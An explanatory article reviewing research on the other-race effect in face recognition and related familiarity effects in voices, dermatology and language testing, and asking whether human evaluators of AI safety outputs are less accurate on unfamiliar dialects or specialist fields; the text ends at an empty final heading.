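# The other-race effect and the accuracy of human evaluators on unfamiliar AI outputs

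## What is the other-race effect, and who evaluates AI outputs?

The other-race effect, also called the cross-race effect or own-race bias, is the tendency to recognise faces of one's own racial group more accurately than faces of other groups. Psychologists have studied it for over fifty years, and much of the interest comes from the courts. Töredi, Mansour and colleagues report in *The Impact of Minority Status on the Cross-Race Effect* that unintentional eyewitness error was present in 27% of recorded wrongful convictions in the United States. A witness is more likely to make such an error when the suspect is of another racial group.

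People who evaluate AI systems may have a similar weakness. Companies and research groups employ people to read what language models write and decide whether it is safe. Some of these texts are in a dialect the evaluator doesn't speak or about a specialist field they have never studied. If evaluators are less accurate on such texts, they will miss harmful outputs in the areas they know least about. Experiments on faces provide a hypothesis and a method for testing it on evaluators, but they cannot show whether evaluators have this weakness.

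### The recognition experiment

In the standard experiment, participants first study a series of faces, one at a time. They then see a longer series that mixes those faces with new ones, and say whether each one is old or new. Correctly calling an old face "old" counts as a hit, while calling a new face "old" counts as a false alarm. Researchers need both rates because a participant who answered "old" every time would have a perfect hit rate without recognising any faces.

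Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, combines the two rates. In its classic form, which *Benefits of multinomial processing tree models with discrete and continuous variables* sets out, every face in the test produces some feeling of familiarity. Old faces feel more familiar on average, but the two ranges overlap, so the participant has to settle on a cut-off and call everything above it old. Two numbers describe the result:

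d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the average familiarity of old faces and that of new faces, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the participant is guessing. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off. It is positive for strict participants, who want a good deal of evidence before answering "old", and negative for lenient ones.

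Zhou, Burton and Jenkins (2021), in *Two Factors in Face Recognition*, ran this experiment with 64 students in York, half of them Black and half White. Each student studied 64 faces and then judged 128, rating their confidence as they went. Half of the faces were Black and half White, and half of each group were celebrities. Afterwards the students marked which people they had known before the experiment, and the researchers used those answers to class each face as familiar or unfamiliar. The design was crossed, meaning that both groups of students judged both groups of faces. If only White students had taken part, a poor score on the Black faces might have come from a harder set of photographs. The researchers excluded four students with very low accuracy, leaving 60 in the analysis.

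| Faces | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Published d′ | Published c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, own-race | 0.68 | 0.06 | 2.19 | 0.51 |
| Unfamiliar, other-race | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.92 | 0.54 |
| Familiar, own-race | 0.91 | 0.05 | 3.13 | 0.10 |
| Familiar, other-race | 0.89 | 0.09 | 2.87 | 0.09 |

For unfamiliar own-race faces, z(0.68) is 0.47 and z(0.06) is −1.55, which gives d′ = 0.47 + 1.55 = 2.02 and c = −½(0.47 − 1.55) = 0.54. For unfamiliar other-race faces, z(0.63) is 0.33 and z(0.09) is −1.34, so d′ is 1.67 and c is about 0.50. With other-race faces, the students recognised fewer of the faces they had seen and mistook more new faces for ones they had seen. A change of cut-off alone cannot produce that pattern, because a more lenient cut-off would raise hits as well as false alarms.

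The published d′ values are a little higher, at 2.19 and 1.92, because they are averages of each student's own d′. The z scale stretches proportions near 0 and 1, so the average of many d′ values differs from the d′ of the average rates. Rounding the rates to two decimals adds to the discrepancy. The values of c differ for the same reasons. The students appear very slightly stricter with own-race faces in the hand calculation and very slightly less strict in the published averages, but the statistical test found no difference in criterion by race.

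Over all the faces, d′ was 2.66 for own-race faces and 2.40 for other-race faces. It was 3.00 for people the student already knew and 2.06 for strangers. Race explained 3% of the variance in d′ and prior knowledge of the person explained 33%, which Zhou and colleagues describe as an effect at least ten times greater. The ratio is smaller on the d′ scale because explained variance grows with the square of a difference. There, the gap for knowing the person (0.94) was between three and four times the gap for race (0.26). The students answered 88.6% correctly for own-race faces and 85.6% for other-race faces, compared with 93.9% for people they knew and 80.4% for strangers.

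Seeing the same photograph twice makes the task easier because participants can remember the picture without recognising the person. A second experiment, with 62 new students, therefore used different photographs in the two phases. Performance on strangers fell sharply, to a d′ of 0.62, compared with 2.41 for people the students knew. The race gap widened slightly, with a d′ of 1.69 for own-race faces and 1.34 for other-race faces, but race explained only 2% of the variance, compared with 60% for familiarity.

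In these experiments, "familiar" means that the participant knows a particular face. Category familiarity is experience with a whole class of things, such as the faces of one group, the texts of one dialect or the answers in one specialist field. An evaluator has never seen a new AI output before and so can rely only on category familiarity. The race comparison is therefore a closer parallel to evaluation than the comparison between known and unknown faces, and it shows the smaller effect. Whether a lack of category familiarity causes that effect is a separate question.

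### How large the effect is

Sixty students is a small sample, but the direction of their results is typical. Lee and Penrod's 2022 meta-analysis pooled 159 journal articles published between 1969 and 2021, with 747 effect sizes and 24,937 participants by Töredi and colleagues' count. The meta-analysis found a moderate effect. People had more hits, fewer false alarms and higher discriminability on own-race faces. They also applied a stricter criterion to own-race faces, so they needed less evidence to judge that they had already seen an other-race face.

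Lee and Penrod's estimates are close to those of an older and much-cited meta-analysis. Meissner and Brigham (2001), in *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces*, pooled 39 articles and nearly 5,000 participants. By their odds-ratio analysis, participants were 1.4 times likelier to recognise an own-race face they had seen, and 1.56 times likelier to claim falsely that they had seen an other-race one. The own-race advantage in discriminability came to 0.82 standard deviations and accounted for 15% of the variability across studies. The difference in criterion was 0.30 standard deviations and accounted for 1%. (The 15% and the 3% in York are not in conflict. The York total includes the large spread that came from mixing celebrities with strangers.)

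There is good evidence of a loss of discriminability, but the evidence of a shift in criterion is less consistent. Zhou and colleagues found no shift by race. In a surprise memory test, *Spotting missing or wanted people* found lower discriminability and a markedly more lenient criterion for Indian faces than for Caucasian ones.

The size of the effect also depends on the viewer's race. Lee and Penrod found a larger effect in White participants, who made up 59% of their samples, than in others. In a recent crossed experiment, *Judgment of Learning Reactivity for Emotional Faces*, White participants scored 0.69 on White faces and 0.62 on Black faces, while Black participants scored 0.66 on Black faces and 0.63 on White faces. In some studies, only one group may show the effect. Töredi, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Does Eyewitness Confidence Calibration Vary by Target Race?*, showed videos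 of staged thefts and then line-ups to 202 White and 203 Asian participants. The White participants identified White targets more accurately than Asian targets, while the Asian participants were about equally accurate with both. A similar gap among evaluators of AI outputs would probably vary at least as much between groups.

### What evaluators do

An evaluator, also called an annotator, rater or grader, is a person who judges whether an AI output is safe, correct or acceptable. In a safety test, the evaluator reads the output and judges it against a written policy. For example, the policy in *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, describes acceptable and unacceptable responses for each of twelve categories of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. Evaluators must judge the model's response regardless of their personal views or their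 opinion of the user's question.

Some of these rules require knowledge that an evaluator may lack. The *AILuminate* policy accepts generic information about a dangerous subject, but not information beyond common knowledge that enables harm. An evaluator who knows no chemistry will struggle to tell the two apart in an answer about nerve agents. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, evaluators check whether the answer has a disclaimer, not whether it is true. A layperson can apply that rule, but wrong advice passes under that category if it has a suitable disclaimer.

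The verdict has the same form as the old/new decision, with "unsafe" replacing "old". An evaluator's detection rate is the share of unsafe outputs they flag, and it corresponds to the hit rate. The false-flag rate is the share of safe outputs they wrongly flag. The two formulas convert these rates into a d′ and a c for each evaluator. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same two ideas to language models. The distinction between d′ and c matters in practice because instructions can move the criterion. Under the *AILuminate* guidance, evaluators assume benign intent when a text is truly ambiguous and send borderline cases for further review. Someone who half understands a dialect will find more of its texts ambiguous, and could pass more harmful ones just by following the guidance.

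In small tests, the human evaluators' verdicts are the result. Large tests have too many responses for people to read. *AILuminate*, for example, has 12,000 prompts in its official set alone. MLCommons considers human evaluation typically the best source of correct verdicts, but it does not scale, so a group of language models gives the verdicts and a small number of human ratings are used to check and improve them. A language model used this way is an AI judge, often called LLM-as-a-judge. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, used the same approach. An AI judge labelled all the responses, and one expert labelled a sample of 320 with the same codebook so that the researchers could compare the two. The few human verdicts matter a great deal in this arrangement, because a mistaken one causes a correct AI verdict to be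 counted as an error.

### Agreement, kappa and ground truth

Ground truth is the correct verdict on an item, determined independently of the evaluators being tested. Face researchers have it automatically because they know which faces they showed. Safety researchers seldom have it, and most instead report agreement, which is how often two evaluators, or an evaluator and an AI judge, give the same verdict.

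Raw agreement flatters evaluators when one verdict is much commoner than the other. Suppose that two people each flag 10% of outputs at random. They will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) without having read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six human evaluators and an AI judge agreed on 86.7% of verdicts about rule violations, with a kappa of 0.71. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists checked whether the comments of human peer reviewers were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of verdicts, but their kappa was 0.12. These figures imply a chance agreement of about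 54% in the first study and 83% in the second, where nearly all the verdicts were identical. A low kappa in such a case does not prove that the scientists judged badly. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently, was 0.81 on the same verdicts.

These agreement coefficients do not measure accuracy. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators can agree perfectly while sharing the same misconception. They give the example of evaluators who count a pupil as engaged only when the pupil raises a hand. These evaluators will agree closely but misjudge every quiet, attentive pupil.

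Safety papers often treat agreement between evaluators as evidence of accuracy. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports that AI judges agreed with people on final responses (κ = 0.741) more closely than people agreed with each other (κ = 0.683), and takes this as support for using the judges as a reliable proxy for human safety judgements. The figures support that use, but they don't show whether the people were right. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, uses the majority vote of five language models as its "ground truth". Human annotators agreed with that vote 81.6% of the time on average, but it is still a consensus and includes any blind spot the five models share. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) comes closer to measuring accuracy, because its AI judge compared each answer with a summary of the expected unsafe answer, written in advance. The judge agreed with two human annotators at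 kappas of 0.92 and 0.90.

An overall agreement rate can also hide where the disagreements are concentrated. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, one human rater and the automated pipeline gave the same label to 72 of 105 responses, a kappa of 0.564. They agreed on 67 of the 74 responses that the rater had labelled as compliance, refusal or a request for clarification, but on only five of the other 31. Three differently worded versions of the AI judge had an average kappa of 0.747 with one another, so they agreed with one another more than the pipeline agreed with the rater.

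Shared ignorance can make the problem worse. Suppose 20 of 100 texts in a dialect are unsafe, but two evaluators don't know the expressions that make ten of them unsafe. Both flag only the ten they understand, so their kappa is 1 but their detection rate is 50%. A third evaluator, who speaks the dialect, correctly flags all 20. This evaluator's kappa with each of the others is only about 0.62, so a manager who looked only at agreement would mistake the only accurate evaluator for the weakest. Testing the evaluators on gold items, which are outputs whose correct verdict is known in advance, would reveal the mistake.

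## Is lack of familiarity the cause?

Most people grow up seeing far more faces of their own racial group than of any other, so lack of practice is the obvious explanation for the other-race effect. Psychologists have also proposed that viewers may notice the race of a face from another group rather than the features that distinguish the person, or that they may be able to tell such faces apart but not make the effort. The cause matters for AI evaluation because evaluators who lack practice need experience or training, while those who aren't trying may only need better instructions.

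### Three explanations

On the perceptual-expertise view, people learn to tell faces apart by practice. Singh et al. (2021) compare this to birdwatching, where people get better at distinguishing a finch from a sparrow after years of looking at birds.

The psychologist Tim Valentine gave this idea its best-known form in 1991. In his model, called face space, each face is a point, and the distance between two points represents how different the faces look to a particular viewer. The dimensions are the features the viewer uses to tell faces apart, which depend on the faces the viewer has met. Suppose faces in group A differ mainly in the spacing of the eyes, and faces in group B mainly in the shape of the jaw. A viewer who grew up in group A might give eye spacing a weight of 1 and jaw shape a weight of 0.3. Two group B faces that differ only in jaw shape, by 3 units, are then 0.9 units apart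 for this viewer, but 3 units apart for a viewer from group B who gives jaw shape a weight of 1.

Other-race faces are therefore crowded together in face space. In a recognition test, a new face that lies close to a studied one feels familiar, so the viewer wrongly calls it old. Crowding lowers d′ even if the viewer tries equally hard with every face.

In 2000, Daniel Levin argued for an attention explanation, in which viewers register race as an extra feature of other-race faces, and this feature draws attention away from whatever distinguishes the individual. Singh et al. cite evidence that people who are quicker to classify other-race faces by race are slower to tell them apart. Novelty seems to play a part, since people with more other-race friends show less of this bias in attention.

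According to the motivation explanation, viewers see that a person belongs to another group, decide that the person's identity doesn't matter to them, and don't examine the face any further.

Under all three explanations, more contact with people of another race should reduce the other-race effect, because contact provides practice, makes the faces less novel and gives people a reason to tell individuals apart. A correlation between contact and the effect therefore cannot show which explanation is right. The explanations differ more in their predictions about how instructions and incentives change recognition.

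| Explanation | More experience | Instructions to look for individual features | Incentives for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual expertise | Helps gradually, if it involves telling people apart | Little help, because the skill is missing | Little help beyond what extra effort adds for any face |
| Attention to race | Helps as the faces become less novel | Help at once, if viewers can control their attention | Help only if they redirect attention |
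| Low motivation | Helps if the people come to matter to the viewer | Help at once | Help at once |

### Contact

Singh et al. pooled 207 statistical tests from 65 papers that measured both contact with people of other races and recognition of their faces. The average correlation was r = −.148, meaning that people with more contact tended to have a slightly smaller other-race effect. Contact explained about 2.2% of the variance (the correlation squared). Meissner and Brigham found almost the same correlation, −.13, twenty years earlier.

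Even this figure may be too high. The unpublished results averaged −.056, which is not reliably different from zero. When Singh et al. estimated how many weak results were missing and filled them in, the overall average shrank to −.050, which accounts for a quarter of one per cent of the variance.

In experiments that manipulated contact by training people on other-race faces, the correlation was much stronger, at −.382, and contact explained 14.6% of the variance. Only nine of the 207 tests did this, so the true correlation could be anywhere between about −.17 and −.56.

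A weak correlation does not rule out a strong causal effect. Most of the studies measured contact with questionnaires, and some only compared people from different countries or counted the years a person had lived abroad, which reveals little about whom they met there. Measurement error of this sort pulls correlations towards zero:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the contact measure × reliability of the effect measure)

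The measure of the other-race effect is noisy too, because it is usually a difference between two test scores. If two face tests each have a reliability of 0.85 and correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the difference between them is (0.85 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or about 0.63. With a questionnaire whose reliability is 0.6, a true correlation of −0.25 would then appear as about −0.15.

Many samples also contain little variation in contact. If nearly everyone in a sample has few other-race acquaintances, the correlation between contact and the other-race effect will be small even if contact substantially reduces the effect. Zhou, Mondloch and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Multi-cultural cities reduce disadvantages in recognizing naturalistic images of other-race faces* by recruiting 120 White and East Asian adults from three cities with very different populations. They found a correlation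 of −.37.

Still, exposure alone doesn't determine accuracy. In the worked example, removing all the measurement error raises the variance explained only from about 2% to 6%. Results also vary so much between studies that Singh et al. estimate the true correlation in a new one could fall anywhere from −.47 to +.21. Some kinds of contact may have no effect, and people's own reports of their contact are poor predictors of how well they will recognise faces.

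### Childhood and adult experience

The age at which people have contact may explain some of this variation. In Singh et al.'s analysis, the correlation was about −.25 for contact between the ages of 6 and 18, and −.13 for contact in adulthood. The difference between contact before and after 18 was statistically significant. The difference between contact before and after 12 was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

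McKone, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *A critical period for faces*, make a stronger claim about the importance of childhood. They tested 373 students of Asian or European descent at Australian universities, including Asian students who had moved to Australia as adults. In each face test, participants learned six faces and then had to pick them out from among others. The students also reported how many of their classmates, friends and neighbours had belonged to each group when they were 5 to 12, 12 to 18, and recently.

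Contact in primary school predicted the size of the effect. All 20 correlations were in the expected direction and 13 were significant. Students with enough early contact had no other-race effect. None of the 16 correlations for secondary school and only one of the 29 for adulthood were significant. Among the students who had moved as adults, those who had been in Australia for five years did no better than those who had just arrived. Friendships had no more influence than living in the same neighbourhood.

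Faulty memory probably doesn't explain this pattern, even though the data are people's recollections. Memories of primary school should be the least reliable, yet only they predicted the effect. The reports of later contact were also accurate enough to predict prejudice, measured by asking people how willing they were to marry someone of the other race. Adoption studies also suggest that childhood contact matters. Koreans adopted by French families between the ages of three and nine have no other-race effect as adults, or even a reversed one.

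Singh et al. found a small correlation with adult contact, and they conclude that contact helps throughout life. The two findings may be compatible. In most places, people who have other-race friends at 25 probably had some at 8, so a study that measures only current contact will pick up some of the influence of childhood contact. McKone and colleagues chose groups in which early and recent contact were only weakly related.

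Adults can still learn, but everyday exposure does not seem to be enough. In a 2009 experiment by Sophie Lebrecht and colleagues, described by Singh et al., White participants practised telling individual Black or Asian faces apart. After five sessions, they had a smaller other-race effect for new faces from the group they had practised on, so they had not only memorised the training set. McKone and colleagues are more cautious about training, noting that thousands of trials with feedback on every answer can produce "some improvement". Advice on where to look may not work at all. *Training Participants to Focus on Critical Facial Features* (Wittwer, Tredoux and colleagues, 2019) found that such training did not reduce the bias.

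### Instructions and group labels

Much of the support for the motivation explanation came from a 2007 paper by Kurt Hugenberg and two colleagues. They told participants about the other-race effect and asked them to look for what made each person distinctive, especially in other-race faces. The instructions reduced the effect and sometimes eliminated it. Because the instructions were only a few sentences long, the participants must already have had the necessary skill.

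Cruz, Palma and colleagues (2023), in *Do individuation instructions reduce the cross-race effect?*, repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan, fixing the method in advance. Their final samples were 310 White Americans and 293 White Portuguese. Each participant studied 20 Black and 20 White faces and then judged 80. The other-race effect appeared in both countries, and the instructions did not reduce it. Only two of ten earlier attempts to replicate the finding had succeeded, according to Palma (2023), in *Pre-registered Research Grant Report by Tomás A. Palma*.

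Hugenberg had since proposed a compromise, the categorization-individuation model, in which people need both experience with a group and a reason to tell its members apart. If so, instructions should work for people who have had plenty of contact with the group, but Cruz and colleagues found no sign of this either. McKone and colleagues suggest that motivation matters only where the groups differ in social status, as White and Black Americans do, but the American half of the replication used that pairing. The replication's result also counts against the attention explanation, unless viewers cannot redirect their attention when asked.

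Researchers can also test motivation by changing the group label on faces while keeping the viewer's experience with the faces constant, so that perceptual expertise cannot explain a difference in recognition. Bernstein, Young and Hugenberg (2007), in *The Cross-Category Effect*, showed White students faces of their own race, labelled as students of their own university or of a rival one. The students recognised the "own-university" faces better. The same thing happened with groups the researchers invented for the experiment.

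The same mechanism probably does not produce the other-race effect. In a follow-up by Shriver and colleagues, a rival-university label made White participants worse at recognising White faces, but neither university label affected their memory for Black faces, which was always poorer. Motivation cannot supply a skill that people lack, although low motivation can apparently impair one they have.

The effect of university labels is also inconsistent. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Own-Group Face Recognition Bias*, found a robust effect only when the other university was in a distant city. Kloth, Shields and Rhodes (2014), in *On the Other Side of the Fence*, found none in 40 Asian and 40 European students in Australia. Whatever the university label, the students' d′ was 0.68 for own-race faces and 0.52 for other-race faces. This was not an exact repeat of Bernstein's experiment, and university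 loyalties may be weaker in Australia than in the United States. The Asian students did look longer at faces from their "own" university, so the labels had some influence on them. Looking longer at own-race faces was not associated with remembering them better (r = .07). Arranging the faces by university instead of by race changed some participants' criterion, but not d′.

### Evidence from brain recordings

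Brain recordings offer a more direct view of the crowding that Valentine's model predicts. For *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception* (2025), researchers in Toronto recorded electrical activity at the scalp while 20 East Asian and 20 White adults looked at photographs of 30 East Asian and 30 White men. They trained a program, called a classifier, to identify from the recordings which of two faces a person was looking at. The classifier was more accurate when both faces were of the viewer's own race.

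The researchers then used the classifier's accuracy on each pair of faces to measure the distance between them and built a face space for each group of viewers. On average, own-race faces were 2.8% further apart than other-race faces for the East Asian viewers and 1.4% further apart for the White viewers. People with a larger other-race effect on a memory test tended to have a larger gap in their brain recordings (r = .41, after allowing for the viewer's race).

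The researchers used the same recordings to reconstruct the faces as the viewers had perceived them. A separate group compared the reconstructions and judged the faces from other-race viewers to be younger, more expressive and more typical of their race. Unfamiliarity seems to remove detail from the perceived face and also distort it in consistent ways.

The recordings support the face-space model, but the differences in distance are small, and the recordings don't show what causes the crowding. Inattentive viewers might produce similar recordings. The own-race advantage was significant in the first of two sessions but not in the second, and the researchers suggest the participants may have been learning. But by then they had seen each photograph more than 60 times, so they may have learned those 60 faces without getting any better at other-race faces in general.

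### People who regularly meet both groups

Members of a racial minority usually see many majority faces, while members of the majority may see few minority faces. Töredi and colleagues examined whether published studies found the other-race effect less often in minority participants. Of the studies with White majority participants, 93% found the effect. Among studies that tested minority participants with White faces, the figure was 52% for Black participants, 58% for Asian participants and 40% for other minorities, though the last figure comes from only five studies. These counts exaggerate the difference if the minority samples were smaller, because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

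Contact could explain such an asymmetry, but so could motivation. People from a minority may have more to lose by failing to recognise an employer or a police officer, and so a permanent incentive to learn majority faces. The evidence on immigrants favours early experience as the explanation. Studies in Australia and Canada found the effect in Asian participants who had recently arrived, but not in those born there. Both groups are minorities in those countries, so minority status alone cannot explain the difference.

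Other findings are harder to explain by contact. Asian pupils at racially homogeneous British schools recognised White and Asian faces equally well, although they probably met few White children. In the study by Zhou, Mondloch and colleagues, White and East Asian people born in Toronto reported about the same amount of contact with each other's group. The White participants were still 5.4 percentage points less accurate on other-race faces, while the East Asian participants were 1.4 points less accurate. With 24 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. Töredi and colleagues found only one direct test of whether minority status explains such differences, and it gave little support to the idea. All the groups in its three experiments showed an other-race effect, and an advantage for majority faces appeared only when the researchers pooled the results.

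A South African study suggests that the relevant experience can be quite local. Black and White South Africans each recognised South African faces of their own race better than those of the other race, but had no such advantage with American faces. Töredi and colleagues take this as evidence for a social cause. The result fits an explanation based on perceptual expertise at least as well, since the participants had grown up among South African faces.

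### What would help evaluators

If inexperience also causes errors in judging text, companies should recruit evaluators with long experience of the dialect or field. For dialects, the face research suggests choosing people who grew up with them, perhaps in the same region. People who speak a minority dialect often know the majority one as well, so they may be able to judge both. Testing applicants on gold items would be safer than relying on their own reports of experience, because reported contact is a poor predictor of accuracy with faces.

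Where experienced people are scarce, evaluators could be trained instead. Lebrecht's results suggest practising on many individual examples over several sessions. Evaluators would judge texts, learn the correct verdict after each one, and then take a test on texts they have not seen. Giving them a list of warning signs would take less effort, but the nearest equivalent for faces failed.

If attention is the problem, evaluators may be noticing that a text is in dialect and taking in less of what it says. Companies could ask them to write down what the text means before they judge it. If motivation is the problem, companies could explain the risk of error and pay for accuracy. The failed replications give little reason to expect much from instructions alone, but they are easy to try. A company could give new instructions to a randomly chosen half of its evaluators and compare the two halves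 on gold items. It should compare d′ as well as detection rates, in case the instructions have only moved the criterion.

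## Can a finding about faces say anything about judging AI outputs?

Recruiting evaluators for their experience of a dialect or field makes sense only if judging texts depends on experience, as recognising faces seems to. The argument from faces to AI outputs has four premises:

1. People recognise faces from groups they rarely meet less accurately than faces from their own group.
2. Lack of experience with the category is a main cause.
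3. Judgements that require understanding depend on experience in the same way.
4. Safety evaluators have to judge outputs from categories they have little experience of.

If all four are true, evaluators are less accurate in those categories. A web search found no published version of this argument about people who evaluate AI outputs. The closest comparison it found is in *Algorithmic voice transformations reveal the phonological basis of language-familiarity effects* (Nakai, Rachman and colleagues, 2023), which likens the difficulty of judging speech in a foreign language to the other-race effect.

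The other-race effect is well established on average, although some groups don't show it. Its cause is less certain. Contact with people of other races correlates only weakly with the effect, but practice at telling individual faces apart reduces it, and experience also matters where race plays no part. Singh et al. describe an experiment with greebles, which are invented objects that look a little like faces. After people had practised telling individual greebles apart, brain regions that combine visual information responded more strongly to unfamiliar greebles. Practice is the likely explanation, because people have no social reason to ignore greebles.

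Whether evaluators lack experience with what they judge depends on how a company assigns the work. The *AILuminate* policy covers both medical and financial advice, and few people will know both fields well. But if a company sent each item to evaluators who know its category, a practice called routing, the premise that evaluators lack experience would be false for its tests.

The argument rests mainly on the claim that judgements requiring understanding depend on experience. If that claim is true and evaluators lack the relevant experience, the conclusion follows without any mention of faces. The face research is only one reason to believe the claim, and studies of tasks closer to evaluation provide better evidence.

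### Separating familiarity from skill and difficulty

Such studies are easy to misread unless their design is crossed, because the unfamiliar material may also be harder. Suppose that speakers of dialect A and speakers of dialect B judge the same outputs in both dialects, with these invented results:

| | Correct on outputs in A | Correct on outputs in B |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 88% | 74% |
| Group B | 78% | 84% |

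Group A does 14 points better in its own dialect, and group B does 6 points better. Across both groups, accuracy is 83% on the A outputs and 79% on the B outputs, so the A outputs are 4 points easier. This adds 4 points to group A's advantage and takes 4 points from group B's. Averaging the two advantages cancels it out:

familiarity gap = (88 + 84 − 74 − 78) / 2 = 10 points

A difference in general skill cancels out too. If the people in group B scored 5 points higher on everything, the gap would still be (88 + 89 − 74 − 83)/2 = 10.

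The calculation averages the two groups' losses from unfamiliarity, which may differ. If group B already knows dialect A fairly well, unfamiliarity might lower group A's score by 14 points and group B's by only 6, with no difference in difficulty. The same four percentages would result. Adding a third group who know both dialects equally well would help, because a difference between their two scores would reflect difficulty alone.

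The study also has to be large enough. If each percentage is based on 200 judgements, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 5.4 points either way, and wider if a few people make most of the judgements.

### Voices in an unfamiliar language

People identify voices less accurately in a language they don't know. Perrachione (2017), in *Speaker recognition across languages*, reports that this effect is reliable across many pairs of languages and several kinds of test.

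In *Reverse Hierarchical Processing of Speech in Talker Identification*, Choi, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained 24 English speakers who knew no Mandarin to recognise four English and four Mandarin voices. The listeners heard ten sentences from each speaker, with feedback on every answer, then had to recognise the same speakers in ten new sentences. They were more accurate in English throughout, and the training helped them more in English. The researchers also fitted a model to the speed and accuracy of the answers. It estimated that the listeners extracted useful information more slowly from Mandarin but required as much of it before answering, so carelessness with the foreign voices does not explain the result.

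All these listeners spoke English, but their results are unlikely to mean that the Mandarin voices were simply harder to tell apart. In *Dual learning systems in talker identification*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2025) found the opposite advantage in 79 Mandarin speakers, who did better with Mandarin than with English, and better with Mandarin-accented English than with English in a native accent.

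Nakai and colleagues tested 20 French and 21 Japanese listeners on sentences in both languages. Each listener heard a sentence twice and had to say whether the second version sounded happy, sad, afraid or the same as the first. French and Japanese speakers may express emotions differently, so the researchers used software to make identical changes to recordings in both languages. On ordinary sentences, the French listeners' scores for the three emotions, corrected for overuse of any one answer, averaged 24.1% in French and 14.3% in Japanese. The Japanese listeners averaged 33.0% in Japanese and 25.9% in French. The familiarity gap is therefore (24.1 + 33.0 − 14.3 − 25.9)/2, or about 8.4 points. The Japanese listeners did slightly better than the French listeners on the French sentences, so a study that used only French recordings would have found no advantage for French listeners.

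The meaning of the words had little effect on this result. An own-language advantage remained when the researchers replaced the words with nonsense, shuffled them, or played the recordings backwards. Nakai and colleagues attribute the advantage to listeners' unfamiliarity with the individual sounds of the other language. The experiment extends the evidence that experience matters from faces to voices, but it is weak evidence about safety evaluation, where the task is to understand a text.

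Other research suggests that meaning matters more. Fan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Talker identification under adverse auditory conditions*, review a long dispute over whether listeners need to understand speech to benefit from knowing the language. In one experiment they describe, English speakers identified voices least accurately from non-linguistic sounds, and did progressively better with Chinese, German, English-sounding nonsense and real English. The improvement from nonsense to real English suggests that meaning helps. Choi and colleagues also cite a null result, in which listeners' native language made no difference when they only had to judge how different two voices sounded, without learning who was speaking.

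### Skin disease on light and dark skin

Diagnosing a rash is more like an evaluator's job, because the doctor applies general knowledge to a new case. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors to diagnose diseases from a set of 364 photographs, naming up to three diseases for each. Among those who completed ten cases, the dermatologists included the right disease 38% of the time and the primary-care doctors 19%.

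Both groups were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin, which is 10% of the dermatologists' overall accuracy and 22% of the primary-care doctors'. The dermatologists' gap was statistically significant only for their first-choice diagnosis, where it was 5 percentage points.

Experience seems to explain some of this. Primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. However, the researchers found no such link for dermatologists, and no link between accuracy and years in practice for either group. The diseases also look different on dark skin. The ring-shaped rash of Lyme disease is typically red or pink on light skin, but may be brown, black or purple on dark skin.

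*Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies that compared doctors' or medical students' accuracy across skin tones. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11 studies, higher in three and not significantly different in two. The participants' own skin type made no significant difference, which suggests that experience matters more than belonging to a group. Some studies found that participants did as well or better on darker skin for conditions that are more common there, such as ringworm of the scalp, and familiarity would explain that too.

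But all 16 studies took place in North America or Europe, and none in a place where most patients have darker skin. Without that half of the crossed design, the studies cannot separate lack of experience from difficulty. Ding and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

### Examiners and familiar accents

Examiners in speaking tests also resemble evaluators because they judge language against a written scale. Carey and Mannell (2009), in *The contribution of interlanguage phonology accommodation to inter-examiner variation*, played recordings of three candidates with Chinese, Korean and Indian accents to 99 examiners for IELTS, an English test. The examiners worked in India, Hong Kong, Korea, Australia and New Zealand. Examiners with prolonged exposure to a candidate's accent gave that candidate higher marks for pronunciation.

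Winke, Gass and Myford (2011) found something similar in *The Relationship Between Raters' Prior Language Study and the Evaluation*, in which 107 people scored 432 recordings from TOEFL, another English test. Scorers who had learned Spanish or Chinese were more lenient towards speakers of the language they had learned.

Neither study had a correct mark to compare these scores with. Examiners who knew an accent may have understood more and marked more accurately, or they may have been too generous. Similarly, if a company noticed that dialect speakers flag fewer outputs in their own dialect, it could not tell without gold items whether they were avoiding false flags or missing harmful texts.

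Familiarity doesn't always influence marks much. Bogorevich (2018), in *Cognitive Processes of Native and Nonnative Teachers as Raters*, found that native and non-native English speakers were equally severe, although familiarity with an accent contributed to variation in individual scores. Carey and Szocs, in *Revisiting raters' accent familiarity in speaking tests*, studied how easy 100 experienced raters found it to understand candidates with familiar or unfamiliar accents. Whether the raters could see the candidates as well as hear them affected the ratings more than familiarity did.

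### Who can spot AI-written text?

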